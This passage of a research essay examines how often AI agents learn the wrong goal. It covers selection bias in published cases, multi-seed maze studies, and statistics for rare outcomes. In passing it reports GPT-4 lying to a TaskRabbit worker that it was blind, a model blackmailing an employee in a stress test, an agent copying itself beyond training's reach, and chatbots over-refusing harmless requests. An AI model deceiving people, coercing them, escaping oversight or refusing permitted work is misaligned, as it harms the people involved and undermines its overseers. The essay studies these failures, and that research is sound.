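These requirements are sensible for a paper that introduces a type of failure, because it needs clear examples, but they also exclude some cases. Requiring bad behaviour after good training excludes agents that never learned their task, like the first tree agent. It also excludes agents that pursued the intended goal after training, and an estimate of frequency needs those negative results. Requiring visible competence excludes systems that break down. The news summarizer did not meet the last requirement, because it sometimes erred in the predicted direction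 but not consistently enough for anyone to identify its goal.

Attributing a goal is much easier in some settings than in others. A maze with a mouse and a piece of cheese has few places to go and few goals to consider. Shah remarked in the same discussion that language models in strange circumstances still look competent in some respects, but are "weird enough" that the team had trouble attributing any simple goal to them. This may partly explain why seven of the eight firm cases from 2022 take place in games or simulated landscapes. Publication does not strictly require a clear goal, though. The published Monster Gridworld agent is only partway between the intended goal and the misgeneralized one, so it is debatable whether any simple task describes its behaviour well.

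Researchers sometimes also select among runs within a set-up. For Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues trained agents with ten seeds for each episode length, discarded the best and worst performers, and averaged the other eight. This keeps outliers from distorting the average, but it is a poor way to count outcomes. If one agent in ten had learned the intended goal and so scored best in the long episodes, the published curves would not show it. The paper doesn't specify whether the ranking used training or test scores. For Tree Gridworld, they plotted one randomly chosen run and reported the same phenomenon with other seeds, which is better evidence that the failure is reliable in that environment.

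### Eight cases from ten attempts or from forty

Readers can't estimate how often attempts produce a clean case unless they know how many attempts were made, including unpublished ones. With hypothetical numbers, eight published cases could come from ten attempts at an 80% success rate or from forty attempts at a 20% success rate. Publishing more cases doesn't help, because sixteen could come from twenty attempts or from eighty.

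The author's reply about DeepMind's designed cases does not say exactly how many ideas were tried. Counting each idea once, it describes three that worked and two that did not (the tree world with shields and the news summarizer), and it mentions "lots of other things". The success rate was therefore at most three in five. It was 20% if "lots of other things" means another ten ideas, and under 9% if it means another thirty. The reply does not cover Langosco and colleagues' four cases.

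Even a complete log of attempts would leave a decision to make. Here is an invented one for the forty attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts | Requirement that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the task | 12 | Good behaviour in training |
| Pursued the intended goal in the new situation | 5 | Bad behaviour in the new situation |
| Broke down, or behaved too strangely to interpret | 15 | Visible competence or an attributable goal |
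| Competently pursued another goal | 8 | None |

The eight clean cases are 20% of all attempts, 29% of the 28 attempts in which the system learned its task, and 62% of the 13 in which it then pursued a recognisable goal. The first figure measures how hard it is to build a demonstration. The other two are closer to the wrong-goal rate, and they differ only in whether they include the messy outcomes.

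The failed attempts at DeepMind that the author described mostly show that clean experiments are hard to build. The agents found a strategy that didn't need the proxy, failed to learn, or behaved messily. No system learned its task and then did what its designers wanted in a situation where the proxy and the intended goal called for different behavior, so these failures are not evidence that systems usually learn the intended goal. The author didn't describe the other attempts. They may have been similar, or many of them may have been systems that generalized correctly, in which case the published cases would be much less representative.

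### Whether competent failure is the default

Another participant in the discussion concluded from the author's account that a system can misgeneralize in strange circumstances and stay surprisingly competent, but that this is not the default in most situations. Shah accepted this for the systems of 2022, which were not "particularly general / competent", but not for later systems, because he expected them to become more general and more competent.

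His reasoning is plausible but incomplete. A more capable system will break down in fewer new situations, so more of its failures will be competent ones, which are easier to recognise. But the same improvement should also produce more systems that competently pursue the intended goal, so it does not determine how often goal misgeneralization occurs. Suppose better models turned all fifteen messy outcomes in the invented log into coherent ones. If these divided between the wrong and the intended goal in the same proportion as the existing thirteen, the number of clean cases would rise from eight to about seventeen. If all fifteen went to the intended goal, it would stay at eight.

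Researchers could test part of this by repeating the abandoned attempts. The news-summary experiment needs only a language model and some essays. Shah's expectation would be supported if newer models consistently invented facts, which the old one did erratically, and weakened if they just summarized the essays.

A more sceptical reader thought the published examples looked like failures of capability. On this view, the tree agent succeeded, since it eventually recovered. The DeepMind researchers answer the general point by arguing that a system that keeps learning can still take an action that stops it from learning any more, such as copying itself to a server where training can't reach it.

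### The same failure under other names

The selection described so far favours cases in which the failure appears, but another kind keeps unplanned failures off the lists. People who come across such a failure usually describe it in their own field's terms, so a search for "goal misgeneralization" misses it.

Whether a case is documented as goal misgeneralization depends a good deal on the term used for it. An appendix by Shah and colleagues counts four older image classifiers as goal misgeneralization, including one for skin cancer that responded to rulers in the photographs. The original studies date from 2016 to 2018, before anyone had published experiments under that term, and such results usually go under "spurious correlation" or "shortcut learning". The researchers had deliberately planted the correlation in only one of the four, a classifier of wolves and huskies, compared with six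 of the nine main cases from 2022. Over-refusal, in which a chatbot refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, is another possible case with its own literature.

Whether such failures count as goal misgeneralization depends on how much competence the system must retain. For all four classifiers, Shah and colleagues list the retained capability as "image feature detection", which almost any classifier that still works would have. By that standard, a large part of the failures described in research on shortcut learning would also count, but almost none would if the system had to carry out a long and skilful course of action.

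Cultural Transmission could also easily have gone unlabelled as goal misgeneralization. Its developers had already suggested training the agent with a wider range of partners, so that it would be more selective about whom it copied. Their suggestion treats the behaviour as a shortcoming of the agent's imitation. The behaviour was classed as goal misgeneralization only after one of the developers pointed it out to Shah and colleagues. A company whose product fails in a similar way may have nobody who knows both the product and the term.

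Failures can also be misclassified. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) groups goal misgeneralization with specification gaming and shortcut learning, as phenomena in which "a mis-specified goal leads to unwanted AI behaviour". In goal misgeneralization, however, the specification is correct. The description is a passing remark in a paper about something else, but anyone who sorted failures by it would put cases of goal misgeneralization under specification gaming.

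The documented cases leave out failed attempts to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, which makes systems seem to learn the wrong goal more often than they do. They also leave out failures reported under other names, which makes naturally occurring cases look rarer and lowers any estimate of the share that arise in deployment. These two errors don't cancel out because they affect different quantities, and the size of each is unknown.

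### What citation leaves out

After a case is published, later authors decide which of its conditions to repeat. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governing groups of AI agents through rules and sanctions that apply while the agents are running. They argue in part that capable models can acquire internal goals that their developers did not intend. They write that the "most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence" comes from studies of goal misgeneralization, and then describe CoinRun, the cheese maze, Keys and Chests, and most of DeepMind's cases.

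Accounts that call these failures "spontaneous" mention that the coin and the cheese were each always in the same place during training, but not that researchers put the cheese there to produce the failure, or that Shah and colleagues say they draw no conclusion about how likely such failures are. "Spontaneous" is defensible in a narrow sense, since nobody rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner as such, but most readers will take it to mean that the goal appeared without anyone arranging for it.

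Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization only by behaviour, so the experiments can meet their definition without showing whether the agents had the "internal goal structures" that Pierucci and colleagues want to establish.

One of their summaries wrongly describes the Cultural Transmission agent as "trained to follow a red expert bot". The agent's reward depended only on its own visits to the spheres, with no explicit reward for following anyone. If it had been trained to follow, then following a misleading partner would have been the intended behavior, and the case would not count as goal misgeneralization.

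Summerfield and colleagues give a better-known example of a result being repeated without its conditions. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes the model trying to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model told the worker that it was a blind person. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model could not.

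### The defence of constructed cases

Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) propose in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that researchers deliberately produce AI systems with dangerous tendencies, much as biologists study a disease in laboratory organisms. They were mainly concerned about AI that deceives the people training it, and thought there was almost no strong evidence of this at the time. They argue that without examples, nobody can study what causes such failures or test whether a remedy works.

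They accept that a constructed case may be no more than an existence proof, but they distinguish four levels of realism. At the lowest, a model shows the behaviour only when researchers explicitly train or prompt it to. At the second, the behaviour appears in circumstances that make it especially likely. At the third, it appears under roughly the training that developers normally use, and at the highest, it appears even though the training was designed to discourage it. Researchers would start by giving the model as much help as it needs to show the behaviour, which the proposal calls "spoonfeeding", and then remove that help step by step. The amount of help still needed gives an idea of how close the failure is to arising naturally.

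On this view, how hard a case is to construct is also evidence. If researchers try hard and can't produce a failure, alignment is probably easier than they expected, but if they produce one easily, the problem is probably more widespread. By that standard, the arithmetic case, which worked at once, should worry people more than Monster Gridworld, which took repeated adjustment.

That inference depends on knowing how much effort each case took, and for the DeepMind cases this information comes from one informal reply. It also depends on why a case was difficult. Tree Gridworld was hard to build mainly because the researchers couldn't get an agent to learn, and that difficulty is weak evidence about which goal an agent would adopt once it had learned. A useful record would separate the effort spent making a system competent from the effort spent making it pursue the wrong goal.

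Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledge that the mechanism that produces a failure in the laboratory may differ from the one that would produce it in practice, so a remedy for the first could have no effect on the second. They propose producing the same behaviour in many ways and looking for explanations that hold across all of them. For example, if a prompt causes the behaviour, researchers can train the model to behave the same way without the prompt and check whether the findings still apply. The published cases of goal misgeneralization offer only limited variety of this kind, since several share a benchmark or a learning algorithm.

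In a discussion of the proposal, one researcher gave an example that is close to goal misgeneralization. Suppose developers fine-tune a capable language model on very easy mathematics problems with perfectly correct answers. The data fit "answer as well as possible", but they also fit "answer as a seventh-grader would", which would include making mistakes on harder problems. The difference between a 0% and a 0.01% chance of learning the second policy could matter a great deal, but detecting it would be very expensive. Even if no failures appeared, it would take about 30,000 training runs to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%. The researcher suggested measuring instead how hard one has to push the model towards the unwanted policy before it becomes as likely as the wanted one. Needing a harder push would mean that the model's initial odds favoured the wanted policy more strongly.

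Another participant doubted that this would reveal much about what models tend to do. He thought such experiments mostly measure what a model can do and what kinds of behaviour the fine-tuning data allows. For the mathematics example, knowing what the data allows is already useful, since it shows whether the data is consistent with two goals, but it doesn't give the probability of either goal under ordinary training.

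### The comparison with ape-language research

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticise constructed evidence by comparing it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers wrote down the most impressive signs, such as a chimpanzee called Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, an initially enthusiastic psychologist, then recorded every interaction between a chimpanzee called Nim and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

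Summerfield and colleagues criticise research on "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers don't want. They object that many of its claims are based on anecdotes, that studies often lack control conditions, and that elaborate scenarios reveal little about how often a behaviour would occur in the real world. They mention goal misgeneralization only as background, so how far the criticism applies to it has to be judged separately.

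The complaint about anecdotes and controls mostly does not apply to the main experiments. When Shah and colleagues repeated CoinRun, they used ten seeds and tested each agent on 1,000 episodes. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been running into coins by chance on its way to the end of the level. In Monster Gridworld, they compared the agent trained on short episodes with agents trained on longer ones and with an agent that moved at random. The InstructGPT example had no similar tests, and the evidence for it is a single published answer about shoplifting.

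The complaint about contrived scenarios applies much more directly. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues criticise, a model blackmailed an employee in a fictional company. They point out that the study's designers had ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and had put it under strong pressure. Making the monsters faster was a milder step of the same kind, because it removed an alternative that the agents had preferred. Running the experiment with more seeds doesn't answer this objection, since every run uses the board that the researchers selected.

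A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers welcomed the critique and agreed with much of it. He disputed the suggestion that the blackmail study had conceded its artificiality only in supplementary material, saying that the study prominently described itself as a stress test. He also argued that controls are critical for a claim about how likely a model is to misbehave, but matter less for refuting a universal claim, such as that a model always follows its specification, because one counterexample is enough.

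The two sides disagree less about goal misgeneralization than the tone of the debate suggests. One well-documented case proves that the failure can happen, even if it took forty attempts to find, and both sides want controls and measured rates for any claim about how often it happens. Summerfield and colleagues answer the defence of anecdotes with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. A single bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern of them would show that the player cheats.

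They recommend reporting how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions, and suggest that pre-registration (publishing plans before running the experiment) may help. They grant that a full set of controls can delay urgent results, but think the field has favoured speed too much. In research on goal misgeneralization, pre-registration would mean fixing the list of set-ups and the test for a wrong goal before training any agents, and then also publishing the runs in which the agent went to the coin.

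## How often the wrong goal is learned when training leaves the choice open

The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. That figure comes from 102 test episodes, not 102 training runs, so it measures how consistently the agent chose the gem from maze to maze (the true rate is probably between 82% and 94%). It doesn't measure how often training would produce such an agent, about which Langosco and colleagues say only that the behaviour was consistent across multiple seeds.

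Other numbers can be misread in the same way. In the Tree Gridworld experiment, one agent used 256 copies of the board for efficiency. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a forum post about which goals agents tend to learn, treats the result as reproducible because the researchers ran these 256 instances.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* repeats its training runs, with eight seeds in at least one experiment, but it reports the average reward and not the share of runs that failed. An average of half the possible reward could mean that half the agents learned to reach the cheese and half learned to go to the corner, or that every agent was right in some mazes and wrong in others. Individual agents do show mixed results. When the researchers took one agent from each training condition and moved the cheese through 122 positions in the same maze, some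 agents reached it in only some of those positions. Anyone counting the runs that failed therefore has to decide how many misses make an agent's goal wrong.

CoinRun raises the same difficulty. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. These agents may have been weakly attracted to the coin, whereas the agents in Shah and colleagues' repeat of the experiment showed almost no attraction to it.

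### The same training run, a hundred times

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the yellow-line experiment with over 1,000 agents and more than 10 million test episodes. The experiment is a clear example of what Friedl and colleagues call an ambiguous training environment, because going to the line and going to the yellow object are the same behaviour when the maze contains no other object.

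Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a problem with the original images. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The agent therefore probably couldn't see the red line that it seemed to reject in many of the original tests. If the line was invisible in half of the 102 episodes and the agent took the gem in all of those, it would have taken the gem in about 78% of the episodes where it could see the line, which is still a preference, but a weaker one. The original yellow line and yellow gem were also slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

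They therefore built a simpler game with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and new objects in pure colours that survived the shrinking. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. For most conditions they trained 100 agents, changing only the seed, which set both the network's starting weights and its training mazes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested each agent on the same 1,000 unfamiliar mazes. They measured competence by the average number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random. They measured preference by how often the agent reached a particular object first. An agent heading for one object can walk over the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time in a test with an invisible object, so they counted 80% as a full preference.

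| Object in training | Background | Choice in the test | Result across 100 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | Red line or yellow gem | Most agents strongly preferred the gem, several had no preference |
| Yellow line | Textured | Green line or yellow gem | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Yellow line | Textured | Blue line or yellow gem | Some agents lost competence |
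| Yellow line | Black | Red line or green line | Roughly even split, with many weak preferences |
| Red line | Black | Yellow line or red gem | Roughly even split |

The first three rows describe the same 100 agents. Most of them seemed to choose by colour when the line was red, but many chose the line when it was green.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how the agent receives an image, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either of those grids, and training gives it no reason to use one over the other. On a black background, a yellow gem appears in the green grid but a red line does not. An agent that relies on the green grid will go to the gem, so an observer will conclude that it prioritises colour over shape. If the line is green instead of red, both objects appear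 in the grid this agent uses.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked whether agents that preferred a green line to a red line also preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The agents did, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second. This relationship is fairly strong, but weaker than the researchers had expected.

A preference for shape is probably also part of the explanation. A yellow gem appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent that relied on green and ignored shape would have no reason to choose a green line over it, yet many agents did. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which suggests it had learned about both colour and shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also don't know why the agents split in the last row of the table. They expected no misgeneralization there because a red line on black is visible in only one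 grid.

These results show that a wrong-goal rate is hard to state even for one set-up, because it depends on the test shift as well as on the training. If the designers wanted an agent that goes to lines, most of the 100 agents fail the test with the red line, but many of the same agents pass the test with the green one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also give no exact figure for either test, since they plot every agent but describe the groups in words like "most" and "many".

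Shah and colleagues expect that one goal will usually dominate. The red-line test fits this expectation, since nearly all the agents with a clear preference had the same one, but the green-line test and the even splits don't. When two cues are about equally easy to learn, which one an agent follows seems to depend on luck, so a single training run could easily mislead a researcher about what the set-up tends to produce.

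### One agent in 512

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three grids, so the agents could learn the task in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, using 1,000 mazes per pair. Only one agent, named Agent-439 after its seed, was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

One case in 512 is about 0.2%, but the exact 95% interval runs from roughly 0.005% to 1.1%. The lower end is the rate at which 512 runs would have only a 2.5% chance of producing at least one such agent. It solves

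1 − (1 − p)^512 = 0.025.

At the upper end, 512 runs would have only a 2.5% chance of producing one or none:

(1 − p)^512 + 512p(1 − p)^511 = 0.025.

So the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92.

Even this range makes the evidence look slightly stronger than it is, because it assumes that someone had named the behaviour in advance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found Agent-439 by sorting and clustering 22 measurements per agent and looking for anything unusual. Its preference is real, since it held over 1,000 mazes, but with so many measurements some agent was likely to stand out on at least one. The rate is higher if it includes agents that are unusual in any way. They list ten of the 512 agents as outliers, or about 2%, though they think one is a statistical artefact. Another had no colour preference and was competent in every test, which a designer might welcome.

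Smaller studies would usually miss a behaviour this rare. If it occurs once in 512 runs, the chance of observing it is about 2% with ten runs and 18% with 100. Reaching a 95% chance takes around 1,500 runs, which on one graphics processor would take about 1,000 hours (six weeks) in the simplified maze and about seven years in the original game.

Developers of large AI models can't repeat training hundreds of times, and a single run gives almost no information about how often training produces the wrong goal. If that run produces a model with the wrong goal, the exact 95% interval for the rate is 2.5% to 100%, and if the model has the right goal, the interval is 0% to 97.5%. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may not hold if the model is retrained with a different seed. They cite earlier research, outside reinforcement learning, in which retrained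 models scored the same on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data.

For people who use a model, how often the wrong goal is learned across seeds matters less than what that model learned. They can test it directly, but only in situations that someone thinks of trying. Agent-439 looked normal until somebody tested it with a white gem and a yellow line. If a model happens to learn the wrong goal, every copy has that goal, so the bad luck doesn't average out across users.

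The rate matters more across many models. Suppose 50 developers each train one model, and each model has the same independent chance of an odd goal. The chance that at least one of the 50 has it is about 0.2% at the lower end of the interval for Agent-439 and 42% at the upper end. A figure from a toy maze shouldn't be applied to large models, but the example shows that 512 runs can leave the rate of a rare outcome very uncertain.

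### Predicting which goal an agent learns

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that training is more likely to produce simpler goals, so these rates may be partly predictable without repeating runs. The argument treats a neural network's parameters as coordinates in a high-dimensional space, where a simple goal fixes fewer coordinates than a complicated one. In three dimensions, fixing one coordinate leaves a plane of solutions and fixing two leaves only a line, so training that starts from a random point is more likely to reach the plane. In CoinRun, "go to the end of the level" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end of the level", so by this argument agents should learn the first.

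The post proposes training a few hundred networks from random starting points and seeing which solutions are common, but reports no data. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran something close to that experiment. Finding a yellow line in the red grid is about as simple as finding it in the green one, so by the simplicity argument, agents should learn each about equally often. On a black background, the agents did split roughly evenly between red and green lines. The argument is less helpful for colour and shape, because it isn't obvious which is the simpler goal.

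A reader of the post replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how much space each solution takes up. If one cue raises the reward early, later cues could add little. The best evidence on this comes from a study that varied the training instead of the random seed.

### Shape over colour in another maze

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young (2026), also uses mazes with coloured shapes. Twelve agents each learned to reach a different object, such as a red cross, with one agent for each combination of three colours and four shapes. The researchers then copied each agent and trained every copy further on one of eight goals, which added 96 agents. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. Another 190 agents trained with a distractor, an extra object that had no effect on reward, for a total of 298.

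Every agent then faced 276 test environments, one for each pair of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had been trained to seek. Each pair appeared in 100 episodes, and the researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, if either.

The agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were largely consistent with one another, although nothing in training required this. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted the choice between those objects. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is an average over all 298 agents and excludes near-ties, in which the two objects' shares differed by less than ten percentage points.

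On average, shape influenced the choices more than colour, the reverse of the 2022 result. Brown and Young connect this to earlier findings that convolutional networks, a standard design for processing images, tend to classify objects by shape. The network design can't be the whole explanation, since Langosco and colleagues' agents used convolutional networks too. The size of the objects may also matter. In the largest of the original mazes, an object took up between one and four pixels by the time the agent saw it, which leaves little room for a shape, whereas Brown and Young drew each square of the maze at 16 by 16 pixels. Size alone wouldn't explain why Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, which could see the shapes, still mostly took the yellow gem over the red line, but the researchers' account of the colour grids might.

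"Shape over colour" is also only an average, as a model that Brown and Young fitted to the choices makes clear. It gives every pair of features a similarity number, collected in a table M. An object's value to an agent depends on how similar its colour and shape are to those of the training goal. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on object *a*, the value of another object *b*, as a fraction of the value of *a*, is

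(b · M · a) / (a · M · a),

where each product adds up the similarity numbers for the two objects' features. For a red cross, the bottom line is 4.52 for red with red, plus 8.88 for cross with cross, minus 0.41 twice for red with cross, which comes to 12.57. The top line for a blue cross comes to 7.87, so a blue cross is worth 63% as much as the goal. A red diamond is worth only 29%, so shape clearly wins.

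If the training goal is a red diamond instead, a blue diamond and a red cross each score about 42%, so colour and shape tie. The cross was the most influential feature, and the diamond was the weakest of the four training shapes. Black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest training colour. An experimenter would therefore report a strong bias towards shape after using only red crosses, but not after using only red diamonds.

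### Goals left over from earlier training

The agents trained in two stages show that the order of training matters. One learned to reach a blue diamond in the first stage and a red cross in the second. It ended up valuing crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. The second stage contained no blue diamonds, so nothing in it penalised the old preference. The other two-stage agents showed the same pattern, whether or not their two goals shared a feature.

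When the two goals shared a feature, training on the second goal strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned the new feature less well. An agent that had learned to seek a red object and then trained on a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross from the start. This supports the idea that the order of learning matters. An agent that could already reach the new goal by its colour had less to gain from learning its shape. A later stage of training with correct feedback can therefore leave an earlier goal in place, and two developers who run the same second stage could get different results if their systems had different earlier training.

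Brown and Young acknowledge that each of these training sequences had only one seed, but argue that the large number of similar sequences partly makes up for this. It does make the averages somewhat more reliable, because comparing all agents that started on blue with all agents that started on another colour involves many training runs. But the 108 agents in the main analysis are not independent. The 96 two-stage agents began as copies of the 12 single-stage ones, so a chance outcome in one of those 12 runs could affect nine agents. Findings about a single agent, such as the one that kept its preference for blue diamonds, are even less reliable, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show that another seed can reverse such a preference.

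The fitted model gives a rough estimate of how much seed luck could matter. It predicts an agent's choices from its training sequence alone, using 57 numbers shared by all 298 agents. Measured by prediction error, it closes nearly four-fifths of the gap between random guessing and scores fitted to each agent's own choices. It does almost as well on sequences left out of the fitting. Seed luck therefore accounts for at most about a fifth of what is predictable, and part of that fifth must come from the model's simplifications. A version that uses only the last stage of training closes about three-fifths of the gap. A version that uses every stage but ignores their order does almost as well as the full model, so which goals an agent trained on matters more than their order.

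These results don't measure how often agents learn the wrong goal. An agent trained on red crosses has no correct answer when it must choose between a red ring and a blue cross, because its designers never said which they wanted. Brown and Young describe what agents prefer after different kinds of training, and a designer who had a specific goal in mind could use such results to estimate how often training would produce an unwanted preference.

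### A survey of fixed features

None of the studies above measures the fixed-feature share or how goal misgeneralization varies with system size, both of which Shah and colleagues wanted to know. Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied colours, shapes and backgrounds, and Brown and Young varied colours and shapes, because those features interested them. Brown and Young used a single network design with 4.8 million parameters, which is tiny compared with language models.

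The Procgen games would be convenient for measuring the share. Their level generators never vary certain features, and these form a finite list that nobody has to invent. The list would include the player's starting side and the coin's position in CoinRun, and the corner of the screen that displays the keys in Heist. Before anyone trains an agent, someone other than the experimenters could draw features from this list at random and decide how far to change each one.

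The researchers would then train agents on the unmodified games and change one feature at a time in the tests. Testing needs no retraining, so the computing time depends mainly on the number of agents trained. Twenty games or variants with 20 seeds each would require 400 training runs. These would take under 300 hours on one graphics processor if each run is as quick as in the simplified maze, and 16,000 hours if each takes as long as in the original.

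Each test could end in success, a breakdown, or competent pursuit of another goal, and researchers would need to set the thresholds between these outcomes in advance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's measures would serve as a model. They use the number of steps an agent takes to reach an object to measure competence, and an invisible object to show how often it hits something by accident. Shah and colleagues' definition adds a check on whether brief extra training with the changed feature teaches the agent the intended task.

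How many features to test depends on how small a share the survey needs to detect. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If 30 features produced no failures, the share could still be as high as 10%. If 300 features produced no failures, the share would be below about 1%, and with 3,000 it would be below about 0.1%. If 30 of 300 features produced the failure, the 95% interval would be roughly 7% to 14%.

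The n in this rule counts independent trials, which is where a survey could easily go wrong. Testing three features with 100 seeds each gives 300 results, but if all the seeds agree about each feature, there are only three observations. The rule of thumb is too crude for so small a number, and the exact upper bound is 63%. More generally, if each feature has m seeds and the results for one feature have a correlation of ρ, then N results are worth about

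N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 features, 20 seeds and a correlation of 0.8, the 6,000 results are worth about 370. At correlations that high, extra features are worth more than extra seeds, although some seeds are still necessary to reveal the cases where luck decides.

Combined changes would need a separate sample. Three hundred features make 44,850 pairs, far too many to examine individually, but the same rule applies to a random sample of a few hundred pairs.

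Researchers could study the effect of size by repeating the survey with larger and smaller networks and the same list of features. They would need about 430 features at each size for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between shares of 10% and 5%, or fewer if they compared the networks feature by feature. They would have to report breakdowns in competence separately, because larger networks could stay competent after more of the changes without being any more inclined towards wrong goals.

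A developer with one large model could run the part of the survey that changes features, since it alters only the tests, not the training. Without a level generator to supply the list of features, the developer would need another rule for choosing them. The result would apply only to that model, and a retrained one could differ from it as Agent-439 differed from the other 511.

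## How many exceptions in training prevent the wrong goal

In most of the published cases, pursuing the proxy goal lowered the system's score in training little or not at all. Ordinary data usually contain more exceptions, meaning distinguishing situations that come up in training. For example, Alice might have asked for a walk in the park a few times a year before the pandemic, and an assistant that booked a restaurant anyway would have scored badly on those days. If a few such exceptions are enough to teach a system the intended goal, the published cases are a poor guide to systems trained on ordinary data. Researchers have added exceptions to several of the set-ups described above, and the number needed to teach the intended goal varied widely.

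### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, each with the coin placed randomly in a different share of the training levels. A share of 2%, or about 2,000 levels if these agents trained on the usual 100,000, made the agents much better at getting the coin in the test. Larger shares helped further. Nobody tried a positive share below 2%, so a smaller one might also have worked.

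The number of useful exceptions was even lower, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident and loses no reward on those levels. Langosco and colleagues also counted how often each agent died or got stuck on its training levels, to distinguish poor play from pursuit of the wrong goal.

When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they let the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, and the trained agents then collected coins placed anywhere in the level. At least two-thirds of the training levels had the coin short of the end, so exceptions were more common than in the original experiment, but they moved the coin a shorter distance from the end.

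The wrong goal may be unusually easy to prevent in CoinRun. The player always starts on the left, so an agent that runs right and grabs the coin when it gets close will come near the coin in most levels. Such an agent would do well in both tests while still tending to go right.

### Cheese near the corner

A similar habit does more harm in Maze, because an agent that heads for one corner may never pass the cheese. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes where the cheese could appear anywhere in a square region around the upper right corner, and they varied the size of that region. Larger regions helped, but the researchers were surprised that the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

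*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these agents, which trained with the cheese in the top right 5-by-5 region. If the cheese is equally likely to land on any of those 25 squares, it is in the exact corner 4% of the time, or somewhat more often when walls take up some of the squares. Yet in new mazes the agent often went to the corner and ignored the cheese. An agent can therefore learn the wrong goal even when exceptions outnumber the regular cases, if the exceptions are all mild in the same way, as when the cheese is always near the corner. The researchers picked this network partly because it misgeneralizes, so the example can't be used to estimate how often training with a 5-by-5 region fails.

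In Monster Gridworld, lengthening the training episodes from 25 steps to 100 produced the exceptions, because it gave the agent time to destroy all the monsters and keep playing without them. Agents trained this way behaved almost identically to agents trained on 200-step episodes, the length used in the test. Once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

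Lengthening the episodes worked whether or not anyone knew which feature mattered. A developer who did it for an unrelated reason would have removed the failure without finding out about it. Shah and colleagues didn't train on any episode lengths between 25 and 100 steps, so the shortest length that works is unknown.

### When training can overlook exceptions

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, includes a theorem about exceptions that are too rare to matter. It concerns a game with many levels, where an agent's return on each level is between 0 and 1. A level is an exception if some policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly falls short of the best possible return by more than an amount C. On every other level, pursuing the proxy goal perfectly is also the best way to pursue the intended goal.

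Let α be the share of exceptions in training and β their share in later use. No real training run finds the exact optimum, so let ε be the shortfall that training tolerates. If

α ≤ ε,

then there is a policy that comes within ε of the optimum in training but pursues the proxy goal perfectly in later use, where it falls short of the best possible return by more than βC. The proof is short. This policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each exception, so its average loss in training is at most α. In later use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

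For example, suppose that 1% of training levels are exceptions, and that an agent passes training if its return is within 2% of the maximum. Over 10,000 levels worth one point each, a perfect agent scores 10,000. An agent that always goes to the corner scores nothing on the 100 exceptions and 9,900 in total, which is above the 9,800 needed to pass. If 90% of levels after training are exceptions, and the agent loses more than half a point on each, it will lose more than 0.45 points per level on average.

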